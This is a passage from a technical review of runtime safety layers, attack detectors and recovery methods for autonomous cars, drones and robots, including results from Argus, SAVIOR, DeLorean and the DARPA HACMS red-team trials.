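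The table gives results for the 220 shorter routes. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes in time without a violation. For the last column, the simulator gave Argus the exact positions of its surroundings, which removed perception errors.

| Driver | Success alone | Success with Argus | Collisions per km alone | Collisions per km with Argus | Collisions per km with Argus and exact positions |
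|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Argus more than doubled the success rate for every driver and had a similar effect on Apollo, raising its rate from 12.7% to 36.8%. It prevented 64% of violations, averaged over all types and both sets of routes. But cars using Argus still hit something four or five times per kilometre, which is far from safe, and none of the drivers completed any of the 20 longer routes, with or without Argus.

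Wang and colleagues also give a formal argument that Argus keeps the car safe if perception and the model of the car's motion are accurate. This argument may not apply widely, because the last column shows about four collisions per kilometre even with exact positions. Other assumptions must often have failed, such as the prediction that pedestrians keep walking at a constant speed.

### Commands that are safe but ruin the trip

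*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests its mission monitor by injecting faulty commands into a simple motorway simulator. The commands could make the car skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or run short of fuel, all without causing a collision. The monitor predicts several steps ahead before it accepts a command.

Each method had 108 runs with the same traffic and faults. The faulty planner completed 44% of its missions on its own. Adding a conventional Simplex layer did not improve this figure, which is unsurprising because the layer checked for collisions and the researchers had chosen faults that need not cause any. A monitor that checked only whether the car was breaking a mission rule at that moment also achieved 44%, although it triggered the fallback about 30 times per run. The predictive monitor achieved 73% with about five fallbacks per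 run, and it reduced the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

The gain also appeared with a learned driver. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, success rose from 28% to 75%.

Looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52%, compared with 72% for four steps, and looking further than four barely helped. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands. This rate rose with the number of steps up to six, then fell to 2% at eight, while mission success varied between 67% and 100% without a clear pattern. These irregular results suggest there were too few fault-free runs to use them for choosing the number of steps.

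The monitor had switched to the fallback in all 30 unsuccessful missions, 24 of which ended in a breach of basic driving safety. The main weak point was therefore the fallback, which followed its lane and slowed down. This was often not enough in dense traffic.

### Carry on, repair or halt

*RobResilience* deals with a question that the driving studies mostly leave to a fixed rule, which is whether a robot should stop at all when it knows that some of its parts are compromised. Its answer has three steps:

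1. If no compromised part is essential to the current task, and the estimated performance is above a threshold, the robot carries on.
2. Otherwise, the layer looks for a set of available repairs that would satisfy both conditions, and applies them.
3. If there is no such set, the robot halts.

The performance estimate is

ψ = e^−(α₁k₁ + α₂k₂)

where k₁ is the number of compromised essential parts, k₂ the number of other compromised parts, and α₁ and α₂ the penalties for each. The threshold is higher if an essential part is affected.

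The researchers tested eight scenarios on a simulated PR2, a service robot with wheels and two arms. In one, the robot was driving to a destination when an attack stopped both arms. With a penalty of 0.04 per arm, the estimate was about 0.92 and the robot finished its task. With a penalty of 0.20, the estimate fell to 0.67, below the threshold of 0.72, and the robot halted. Repairing one arm raised the estimate to about 0.82, and the robot finished its task.

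The attack was the same each time, and the robot did not need its arms to drive. Only the penalty the designer chose differed, so the formula reflects how cautious the designer was rather than how well the robot was working.

When an attack stopped the left wheels and no repair was available, the robot halted even though its estimated performance was still above the threshold. When an attack slowed the left wheels and one arm, the layer repaired the wheels and the robot finished 1.8 seconds late. For another scenario, with repeated attacks and repairs, a table in the published account lists the task as halted, while the text describes it as finished.

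The layer detected every attack because the researchers had set the detection threshold to zero, and every repair worked completely. They recommend repeated runs and imperfect detection as future work. The tests show that the software follows its rule, but not whether the rule leads to good decisions when it is unclear which of the robot's parts are compromised.

### The cost of needless braking

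The studies measure the cost of false interventions so differently that their figures cannot be ranked.

| Design | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | Speed over time while passing an obstacle in the next lane, without a fault | Some extra braking; no rate given |
| Synergistic Simplex | Completed routes past an obstacle in the next lane | 70%, against 10% for Perception Simplex |
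| Argus | Takeovers with no violation in the following three seconds | About 36% of takeovers |
| Mission-level framework | Acceptable commands rejected in runs without faults | 1% to 11% of commands |
| *RobResilience* | Not measured | None |

The rates of 1% and 36% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of acceptable commands and the second is a share of interventions. Suppose a layer rejects every dangerous command and 1% of the acceptable ones. About half of its interventions are needless if one command in 100 is dangerous, and about 99% are needless if one in 10,000 is. Wang and colleagues chose routes full of hazards, so the share of needless takeovers would probably be much higher in ordinary traffic.

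Their definition counts a takeover as necessary if a violation would otherwise follow within three seconds, but a successful takeover prevents the violation that would prove it was needed. They do not explain how they counted these cases.

Argus also shows that reducing needless takeovers can mean missing more hazards. In tests on ten routes with UniAD, acting on a single warning caught every hazard, but 70% of the takeovers were needless. Requiring eight warnings out of ten reduced this to 40% but missed half of the hazards. Wang and colleagues adopted four out of five, which caught every hazard on these routes, with a third of the takeovers needless.

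A fairer comparison would run several designs with the same driver, on the same routes, with and without faults. *Certifiable State Integrity* proposes a similar test for a car that drives onto a slippery patch. Each method would run inside the same safety layer, and researchers would report false interventions and recovery as well as safety violations.

### What the simulators leave out

Deleting an obstacle from a list simulates a simple failure. Real perception can detect a pedestrian in one frame and lose her in the next, as in the fatal collision in which the system kept changing its classification. Perception Simplex repeats its comparison whenever either list changes, so intermittent detection might make it apply and release the brakes repeatedly. Replayed commands are also simpler than real ones because they can't change when a layer intervenes. A running neural network may command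 more acceleration when the layer slows the car.

Simulated time can also make a layer look better than it would on a real road. In Argus, 60 frames represent three seconds, so each frame covers 50 milliseconds of driving. On the researchers' computers, the monitor took about 365 milliseconds to process one frame. At that speed on a real road, four warnings would take almost 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 29 m. The monitor would need to run about seven times faster to match the simulated timing. The fallback's speed formula also assumes a braking deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road.

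None of these experiments shows whether the gains would hold if a sensor failed. Wang and colleagues place sensor faults and control delays outside the scope of Argus, and *RobResilience* attacked only moving parts. The gap is especially serious for the two designs by Bansal and colleagues, because the layer brakes only for obstacles that its own LiDAR detector has found. If the LiDAR stopped registering a parked lorry that the learned driver had also missed, the layer would find no disagreement, and the car would drive on without an alarm.

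## Experiments with false sensor data on drones and robots

In experiments on drones and wheeled robots, detectors have usually raised an alarm within a second of a sudden false reading. Keeping the vehicle on course afterwards is harder. A drone that flies on predictions alone can be many metres off course within half a minute, but it stays much closer if it keeps using the sensors that are still correct.

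The driving or flying software worked normally in these experiments. Researchers mostly produced the false readings by adding an error to the sensor data. This let them control the size of the error precisely, but it may not reproduce how a real sensor behaves under interference.

### A robot that identifies the false sensor

Guo and colleagues tested their 2017 detector on a Khepera III, a small robot with two driven wheels. It had an encoder that measured how far each wheel turned, a LiDAR and an indoor positioning system. In each run, the robot passed three obstacles while travelling a little over two metres at about 5 cm/s.

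The detector checks the sensors against the robot's predicted motion instead of taking a vote. It considers several hypotheses at once, each of which assumes that a different sensor is trustworthy. For each hypothesis, it uses the trusted sensor to calculate how the wheels moved, then predicts the other sensors' readings from that movement. It adopts the hypothesis that fits best.

Of the 20 runs, 11 included an attack. The detector caught all 11 and identified the affected devices.

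| What was affected | Runs | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning system | 2 | 0.24 and 0.30 s |
| Wheel encoder | 1 | 0.43 s |
| LiDAR | 2 | 0.23 and 0.55 s |
| Wheels | 2 | 0.49 and 0.76 s |
| Wheels and positioning system | 1 | 0.59 s (wheels), 0.50 s (positioning) |
| Two of the three sensors | 3 | 0.29 to 0.43 s |

Wheel alarms took longer than sensor alarms because the detector required three suspicious results out of six for a wheel and two in a row for a sensor. The wheel rule was meant to prevent bumps in the floor from triggering an alarm. The detector also tested the two wheels together, although it estimated the error of each one separately.

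The average false-alarm rate was 0.86%, and the average rate of missed detections was 0.97%. Both are percentages of time, not of runs, so they depend on how long each attack lasted. The average detection delay for sensors, 0.35 seconds, is 1% of a 35-second attack but 7% of a 5-second one.

The robot moved less than 2 cm during such a delay, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 7 m. Guo and colleagues expect shorter delays on faster vehicles, which usually have faster control cycles.

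They also acknowledge that carefully coordinated false data could make the detector choose the wrong hypothesis. It would still raise an alarm if one sensor were reporting true data, but it might identify the wrong device as the source of the false data. This error matters little if an engineer investigates later, but much more if the vehicle automatically stops using the sensor identified.

### Fewer false alarms from better predictions

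Drones move faster than the Khepera and tilt as they turn, so their readings are harder to predict. Many detectors of false sensor data on drones check physical invariants, which Akowuah and Kong define in a survey as properties that always hold for a physical system.

*Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018), by Choi, Lee and colleagues, introduced a check called control invariants. It uses a model that combines the vehicle's physical properties, its control algorithm and the laws of physics to predict how a healthy vehicle responds. The researchers inserted the check into the control programs of eleven vehicles, including a ground rover and drones with four and six rotors. It detected false sensor data, false actuator signals and altered control settings.

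*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) identified two weaknesses in this method. First, it uses linear equations to model a drone's nonlinear motion. When a drone holds its height, its sideways acceleration is g × tan(tilt). The linear approximation, g × tilt, with tilt in radians, is only 1% too low at 10° but 17% too low at 40°. The detector needs a higher threshold to tolerate such errors, so it also misses small false readings. Second, the method adds up errors over a fixed period, then restarts from zero, so a small persistent error may never reach the threshold.

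SAVIOR uses the standard nonlinear equations of motion, of which a four-rotor drone has twelve. Engineers estimate unknown values, such as rotor thrust, from recorded flights. A cumulative-sum test tracks the residuals, the differences between predicted and measured values, without a fixed time window. At a setting that caught almost every attack on a drone, SAVIOR had a false-alarm rate below 2%, compared with about 40% for the 2018 method.

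SAVIOR raised an alarm 0.2 seconds after a drone's satellite positions became false. On a model car that followed a line on the floor, it raised an alarm 0.1 seconds after a false camera image shifted the line's apparent position by half a metre. Both vehicles still went off course, because SAVIOR only detects false data.

Wind causes false alarms because it moves the drone in ways the equations do not include. There was little wind during the real flights, so Quinonez and colleagues simulated a gust. SAVIOR raised a false alarm, but not when the drone also had a wind sensor. Adding the sensor is a reasonable solution, although it is another device that can fail.

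### Replacing the reading or the command

Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) moved from detection to recovery in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*. Their software sensors predict what each real sensor should read, and the vehicle uses the prediction when a reading becomes suspect. The team reported that this prevented crashes under various attacks on several sensors.

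*PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the vehicle's control commands during an attack instead of its sensor readings. A machine-learned feed-forward controller runs alongside the main controller, imitates its commands in normal operation and takes over during an attack. Feed-forward controllers rely less on correcting the latest measured error, so a false reading should disturb them less. In tests on six vehicles, three of them real, 83% of missions succeeded under attack, and there were no false alarms in normal operation.

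Learn-to-Recover, another design from 2020, runs a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) alongside a drone's ordinary controller. *SpecGuard* also trains its recovery controller this way. One version of SpecGuard acts only after an alarm, and the other controls the vehicle all the time. The training covers 12 mission rules taken from two common autopilots, and the tests used two simulated and two real vehicles.

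In a third approach, when an alarm sounds, the vehicle predicts its motion from the last trusted state it saved and computes commands that should return it to its path. An earlier version computed these commands with a standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator, and ignored every sensor after an alarm, even if only one was giving false data.

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) added a step that identifies which sensors are giving false data. Its system, DeLorean, checks every quantity derived from a sensor, such as position or rotation speed. If a quantity changes by more than its normal range in two successive checks, DeLorean replaces that sensor's readings with predicted values and keeps using the other sensors.

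Dash and colleagues compared four methods on a simulated drone and a simulated rover, with 100 missions per method on each vehicle. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 m of its destination without crashing or stalling. The table gives the success rate, followed by the crash rate.

| Types of sensor falsified | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Saved state, all sensors ignored | DeLorean |
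|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64%, 20% | 100%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 2 | 20%, 56% | 20%, 64% | 84%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 84%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| 4 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 82%, 4% | 88%, 4% |
| 5 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 82%, 4% | 82%, 4% |

The sharp drop in the first two columns shows how much those methods depended on the remaining sensors. Dash and colleagues explain that the prediction error is tolerable when one sensor gives false data but grows when several do. The PID-Piper result is particularly credible because it came from the laboratory that built PID-Piper.

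With one false sensor, missions were 2.4% longer under DeLorean and 14.5% longer under the method that ignored every sensor. The two methods were identical when all five sensors were false, because DeLorean had no true sensor left to use.

On three real drones and a rover, DeLorean's average success rate was between 92% and 94%, with no crashes. All missions succeeded when up to three types of sensor gave false data, and 80% succeeded when all five did. The failed missions ended about 16 m from their destination on average. All these tests assumed no obstacles in the vehicle's path, so a vehicle could stray several metres without hitting anything.

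### How long predictions last

In one test by Dash and colleagues, a real drone was supposed to climb to 10 m and later land at a set point. Its satellite positions and accelerometer readings were false for 25 seconds during the climb and for 30 seconds around the landing. The drone used the method that ignores every sensor, so it flew on predictions both times. It rose to 18 m and landed 15 m from its destination, taking about 20 seconds longer than planned.

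A very small modelling error is enough to cause this. A constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. An error of 0.026 m/s², about 0.3% of gravity, would put the drone 8 m too high after 25 seconds. The drone would be 1.3 m too high after 10 seconds and 32 cm too high after 5 seconds.

Sideways errors can grow faster. If a drone also loses track of its tilt and its estimate is off by 1°, its sideways acceleration is wrong by about 0.17 m/s², and it drifts almost 9 m in ten seconds. The time limit for flying on predictions therefore depends on how accurate the model is, which sensors still work and how much room the vehicle has.

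A drone using DeLorean flew a similar mission while the same two types of sensor gave false data. It stayed within 1.5 m of its planned path during the climb and landed at the destination. The second attack was ten seconds shorter than in the earlier test, but most of the improvement probably came from the three types of sensor that the drone kept using.

Predictions also need a correct starting point. DeLorean saves the vehicle's states in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. After an alarm, it discards the current block and starts from the previous one. Dash and colleagues chose this length because a small, persistent error in satellite positions could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. The model may therefore have to predict many seconds of motion before recovery begins.

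*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes similarly long delays in residual detectors generally when an error grows slowly.

*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) focuses on how a drone manoeuvres after detecting an attack. If the drone's reported position does not fit its commands, the system predicts its altitude from a physical model and returns it to a safe height. It recovered drones faster and more often than software sensors or an earlier method based on a linear-quadratic regulator. Keeping the true sensors improved the result only slightly, perhaps because a quick return to a safe height leaves less time for errors to grow.

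Another option is to use a new measurement instead of predictions. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), simulated drones measure the distances between them to work out the shape of the swarm. A few drones with trusted positions are then used to locate the swarm on the map. In 20 runs with eight drones, false satellite data caused an error of 10.1 m, and the method reduced it to 0.39 m.

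The error after recovery stayed roughly constant as the false satellite positions drifted further, because each new set of distances corrected the estimate. For the same reason, the corrected position can be less accurate than the raw satellite position while the drift is still very small. The method also tolerates some drones reporting false information, although the error rose from 0.31 m when a quarter of the drones did so to 2.27 m when half did.

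### Losing the link instead of the reading

Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues studied lost communication rather than false sensor readings in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception* (2026). Their TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, received speed commands over Wi-Fi as it drove around a square with one-metre sides, taking a minute per lap. A transmitter jammed the Wi-Fi link for five seconds.

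With a single Wi-Fi connection and a fixed threshold for detecting jamming, the robot took an average of 6 seconds to reconnect on another band, longer than the jamming lasted. A learned detector reduced this to 2.5 seconds. A third design used the same detector but kept two connections open all the time, so it only had to redirect the traffic, which took 141 milliseconds. In the 15 runs the researchers analysed, the error in the robot's path fell 78.9%, from 2.84 cm with software reconnection to 0.60 cm with two connections.

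The 141 milliseconds run from the alarm to the restored link, so they exclude the time taken to detect the jamming. The fixed-threshold detector took about 0.6 seconds to raise an alarm. If the learned detector took about as long, the robot would have had no link for roughly three quarters of a second.

The paper also overstates how consistent the improvement was. It says that the worst lap with two connections was better than the best lap with software reconnection, but their errors were 0.88 cm and 0.70 cm respectively. The average improvement is still large, though it was measured with one slow robot and one simple jammer. Barajas and colleagues note that a jammer able to follow the link to the other band could defeat the design.

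### Why the figures are hard to compare

The studies count false alarms differently, and a detector's rate can change sharply when conditions change.

| Detector | Conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Indoor robot | 0.86% of moments in time |
| SAVIOR | Its designers' tests on a drone | Below 2% |
| SAVIOR | Simulated drone in wind | 4 of 20 missions |
| PID-Piper | Its designers' tests without attacks | None |
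| PID-Piper | Simulated drone in wind | 3 of 20 missions |
| DeLorean | Simulated drone in wind | 1 of 20 missions |

Dash and colleagues ran the wind tests at 15 km/h, or about 4 m/s. Quinonez and colleagues say that a drone's controller can usually compensate for wind below about 5 m/s, so wind that the drone can handle may still cause false alarms in its detector. DeLorean had the fewest false alarms, but with only 20 missions per method, the difference between one and three could easily be chance.

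Designers also choose very different thresholds. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) simulates a drone whose satellite and LiDAR readings are false at the same time, and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm per reading. At ten readings a second, each of the two sensors would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Guo and colleagues used 0.5% for sensors and required two suspicious results in a row.

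Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *QUADFormer* that no fixed threshold suits both gentle and violent manoeuvres, so they train a neural network to recognise false data from the pattern of residuals. They count correct alarms per time step, so their scores are not comparable with the results of DeLorean's missions either.

Few studies test defences against an attacker who knows how they work. Guo and colleagues estimate that such an attacker could shift a robot's reported position by up to 2 cm, or change its speed by up to 6 mm/s, without triggering an alarm. They argue that the robot's controller would stop these errors from building up. This is convincing for an accurate indoor positioning system, but Dash and colleagues put the normal error of a satellite receiver at about 5 m. A detector that has to tolerate errors that large lets an attacker shift the reported position much further.

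Quinonez and colleagues simulated false altitude readings as large as each detector would allow without raising an alarm. The drone protected by the 2018 method crashed within 20 seconds. With SAVIOR, the drone's height changed slowly and returned to normal when the false data stopped. They accept that no detector can be perfect and propose judging each one by how far an undetected attack can push the vehicle off course.

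Dash and colleagues tested three kinds of false data designed to avoid early detection on a simulated drone. Two entered DeLorean's saved history and moved the drone 3.3 m and 2.1 m off its path, but it recovered both times. They argue that errors small enough to escape detection are also too small to spoil the recovery. This is plausible in open air, but a 3 m deviation could be too much beside a building.

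Blocks longer than the detection delay do not fully solve the problem, because false data can begin in one block and trigger the alarm in the next. DeLorean could go back one more block, but it would then start from an older state and rely on predictions for longer.

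## Isolation experiments and red-team trials

Other researchers have crashed the autonomy engine or let an attacker control it, instead of feeding the vehicle false sensor data. To survive this, a resilience layer has to isolate the engine so that nothing it does can disable the fallback controller. The isolation held in nearly all published tests. But most attacks on research prototypes only imitated real intrusions, and in the most demanding trials, which professional testers ran on a helicopter, the isolated software was the camera software, not the software that flew the aircraft.

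### A monitor that times the software

*S3A* put the fallback controller and decision module on a separate chip. It also had the monitor track a new signal, the running time of the main computer's software. A simple control program takes nearly the same time on each run because it repeats nearly the same calculation, so any code that an intruder adds shows up as a delay.

The test machine was an inverted pendulum on a cart, not a vehicle. An ordinary computer ran the complex controller 50 times a second and sent the chip a message at the start and end of each calculation. It also sent messages while idle, so that an intruder could not work unnoticed between calculations. The calculation normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds. To allow for variation in the connection, the chip accepted times from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds and switched to the fallback controller if a calculation fell outside that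 range.

The researchers imitated an intrusion by adding arithmetic to the control program. Even the smallest addition took the program outside its normal range, which the chip could detect within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, they relied on the physical check alone and sent the motor a command that would topple the pendulum as fast as possible. Detection took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds at 50 cycles a second. (A table in *S3A* gives 10 milliseconds, which doesn't match.) A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in 100 milliseconds and about a tenth of a millimetre in 5.7 microseconds.

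This speed depends on software with very regular timing, which the researchers achieved by disabling interrupts during the calculation and turning off a neighbouring processor core. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the time for a full exchange with the neural network varied more than 3,000 times as much as S3A allowed, so an intruder could run a lot of code within that variation without being detected.

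The main computer also reports its own timing, so an intruder who sent the right messages at the right moments could pass the timing check. S3A would then depend on the physical check, which catches only the dangers its designers listed.

### Software that uses up shared resources

A small drone may have no room for a second computer. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* describes ContainerDrone, a quadcopter that ran both controllers on one Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer with four processor cores. The complex controller ran in a container with its own core, and the fallback controller ran on the host operating system. The container had no direct access to the sensors or motors, so the host sent it sensor readings over an internal network link, and the complex controller returned motor commands 400 times a second.

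A container keeps an intruder from changing the fallback controller's data, but the container and the controller still share the memory hardware and the link between them. The intruder can therefore attempt a denial of service by using up a shared resource so that other programs cannot finish on time. ContainerDrone limits how much of each resource the container may use. Its monitor also hands control to the fallback controller if commands stop arriving or if the drone's tilt is too far from what it should be.

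The designers attacked the drone from inside the container while it held its position indoors.

| What the attack affected | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | None | The drone drifted and soon crashed |
| Shared memory | Limit on each core's memory use | The drone wobbled briefly, then steadied |
| Network link to the host | Tilt rule | The drone flew in widening circles until the fallback controller steadied it |
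| Complex controller, shut down in flight | Missing-command rule | The fallback controller took over |

The program that crashed the drone ran on its own core and could not access the fallback controller's data. It caused the crash by slowing the memory the two shared. A layer that shares a computer with the autonomy engine therefore has to protect its timing as well as its data.

The evidence is also thin because the designers show only one flight for each case and report none that tested the limits they describe on processor use. They assume that an intruder cannot break out of the container. The container shares a kernel with its host, which ran ordinary Linux, so its isolation depended on a very large amount of trusted code. They recommend a verified operating system instead, but say that no existing autopilot hardware worked with one.

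They chose a container over a virtual machine because it used almost no processing power. The four cores were idle 95% to 99% of the time with a container running, compared with 77% to 86% with a virtual machine. This comparison overstates the usual overhead of virtual machines, because theirs emulated a different processor in software. Modern hypervisors usually have hardware support and much less overhead.

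### Neural networks behind a hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues used such a hypervisor to separate the neural networks in their inverted pendulum and rover from the monitor and the motors. The networks were small. The pendulum's had 769 adjustable values, which the researchers set by simulated evolution, and the rover's had two layers of 100 neurons.

In the pendulum test, someone pushed the pole hard. The neural network's response moved the pole towards a fall, the monitor switched to the fallback controller, and the pole returned to near balance before the network regained control.

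The researchers tested the rover's ability to stop in two ways. In one test, they replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of 3 m/s and pointed the rover at a wall. The speed limits slowed it in stages, and it stopped before reaching the wall. In the other, they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The layer ordered a stop within one LiDAR cycle of 100 milliseconds, in which a rover at 1 m/s moves 10 cm. A person then had to confirm that the rover could continue. The researchers also timed 3,000 cycles of its trusted program, including the wait for the neural network, and all of them met the 100-millisecond deadline.

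The simulated attack that doubled the rover's speed commands was much less realistic. An outside user changed one number through a channel that the researchers had built for the purpose. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not be a proper cyber-attack. Nobody tried to break out of the untrusted virtual machine, so the experiment tested the speed limits but not the virtual machine's isolation.

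It also exposed a weak point in the speed limits. The researchers had kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justified this by saying that the neural network could never command more than 1 m/s. The attack raised that limit to 2 m/s, which shows that the rover's side clearance had depended on the correct working of the software that the layer was meant to guard against.

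### The seL4 microkernel

Isolation of this kind depends on the program that enforces it. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have used proof-checking software to prove that the code meets its specification. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the proof is about 480,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven more, and improving the proof tools took another nine.

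seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability works like a key that fits one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and it also fixes what the holder may do with that object. If the camera software has no capability for the channel to the flight computer, it cannot send anything on that channel. This remains true if an intruder gains full administrator rights over the Linux system in which the camera software runs, because those rights apply only inside that system's virtual machine.

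*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) explains what the developers have proved about this mechanism:

- No component can ever gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it.
- No component can change data unless the policy allows it.
- In a suitably configured system, no component can learn about another without permission.

The last of these proofs does not cover timing channels, through which a program learns something from how long an operation takes. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation on seL4, lists two further gaps. The developers had not yet verified the kernel's start-up code, and their model simplified the processor's caches and memory management. None of the three properties limits how heavily a program may use shared memory, and heavy use of it brought down ContainerDrone.

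### HACMS: a quadcopter and a helicopter

The strongest test of seL4 on vehicles came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that ran in three 18-month phases. The air team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter, which any researcher in the programme could use, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that is about 10 m long, weighs about 2.1 tonnes and can fly with or without a pilot. Each aircraft eventually had a flight computer, which kept it stable, and a mission computer, which handled the camera and communication with the ground.

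The red team came from the research company Draper and the security-testing company AIS, according to Aviation Today (2016). It first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, including their documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. It took control of the quadcopter in flight and locked out the legitimate operator. The helicopter's developers, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018) that the red team compromised the helicopter in less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors in components from other suppliers. The red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

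The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code in the quadcopter's software, according to DARPA's *HACMS* case study. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a programming language that prevents the memory errors that many intrusions exploit. They also proved that the aircraft would discard any malformed or unauthenticated command.

Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved all the mission software, along with its Linux system, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, but it let them divide the software among several virtual machines connected only by narrow channels. They then replaced the most critical parts with small components that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in Linux, and the engineers assumed that an intruder could take it over.

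The red team's access grew as the programme went on.

| Stage | What the red team had | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Start, all vehicles | Six weeks, documents, source code, unrestricted access | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, documents, source code, wireless access only | No break-in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus administrator rights in the Linux partition that held the camera software | No escape from the partition and no effect on flight |
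| Phase 3, helicopter | Harmful software in the camera and on a maintenance device | Some subsystems compromised, but no effect on safe flight |

In one Phase 2 test, the red team attacked the quadcopter from inside the Linux partition during flight. They destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

The last helicopter flight took place in February 2017 in Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard who did not need to touch the controls. The harmful camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The software on the maintenance device tried to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. Cofer and colleagues report that the upgraded helicopter defeated both attacks.

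The aircraft had also gained a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep an aircraft inside a set area. The developers proved the helicopter's geofence correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. This part of HACMS comes closest to a full resilience layer because it checks what the aircraft is doing as well as which programs may send messages to which others.

The rest of HACMS solved an easier problem than a driverless car presents. A helicopter can keep flying without its camera software, so containing the damage was enough. In a driverless car, the isolated software would be the autonomy engine. The car needs a new command from it many times a second, and a compromised engine could send bad commands through the permitted channel. The car would therefore need a command check and a fallback controller as well as isolation.

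### What a failed break-in proves

The HACMS red team failed even though conditions favoured it. It had the source code, which an outside attacker would rarely have. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members took part in design meetings. The team had also broken into the original aircraft quickly, so its later failures were not due to a lack of skill.

Starting inside the Linux partition made the test even stricter. The researchers had changed the programming language, the authentication and the operating system between the first assessment and the later ones, so any of these changes could explain a failure to break in from outside. An intruder who already has administrator rights in one partition has got past most of these protections, so the failure to get any further is good evidence that the isolation between partitions works.

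The length of a trial limits what its result can show. Suppose an aircraft has one hidden weakness and a team has the same chance of finding it each week. If finding it takes two weeks on average, the chance of missing it in six weeks is e^(−6/2), or about 5%. If it takes a year on average, the chance is e^(−6/52), or about 89%. Six weeks without a break-in is therefore strong evidence against weaknesses that are easy to find, but almost no evidence about hard ones. The test periods also do not amount to one longer trial, because the software changed from one phase to the next.

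In the remote tests, the rules barred the red team from touching the aircraft or attacking its hardware, which the programme assumed to be correct. The rules also excluded radio jamming because no software on the aircraft can prevent it. The developers could only specify what the aircraft should do once it lost contact. The helicopter's flight computer still ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

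The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, calls the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and says the team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. DARPA makes the stronger claim that nobody has yet hacked the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that attackers at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, also failed to hack the quadcopter.

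Proofs and red teams are most useful together. A proof can rule out weaknesses that six weeks of searching would miss, and a red team can discover that the proof's model is wrong. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor). Other researchers tested it on many randomly generated programs and found errors only in a part that the developers had not verified and in the model of the hardware.

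### Adding filters, monitors and gates

HACMS needed a large team of specialists. DARPA's later programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to give ordinary engineers tools for adding similar protection to a design. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* describes the resulting toolset, BriefCASE.

The engineer starts with a model of the vehicle's software that lists the components and the connections between them. As Collins Aerospace's *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (2020) explains, analysis tools examine the model and propose security requirements. The engineer chooses a change that would meet a requirement, and BriefCASE alters the model and records why the change meets it. Three of the changes insert a new component between existing ones:

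- A filter examines each message and drops any that is invalid.
- A monitor checks that several streams of messages keep the right relationship to each other over time. *Take a SEAT*, a talk on these changes, defines both this and the filter.
- A gate passes or blocks messages, depending on what a monitor has found.

On a drone whose planning software sends routes to the autopilot, a filter could reject a waypoint at a latitude of 95°, because latitudes end at 90°, but it could not catch a valid waypoint that nobody had requested. A monitor that received both the ground station's requests and the planner's routes could detect the mismatch, and a gate could then keep the route from reaching the autopilot.

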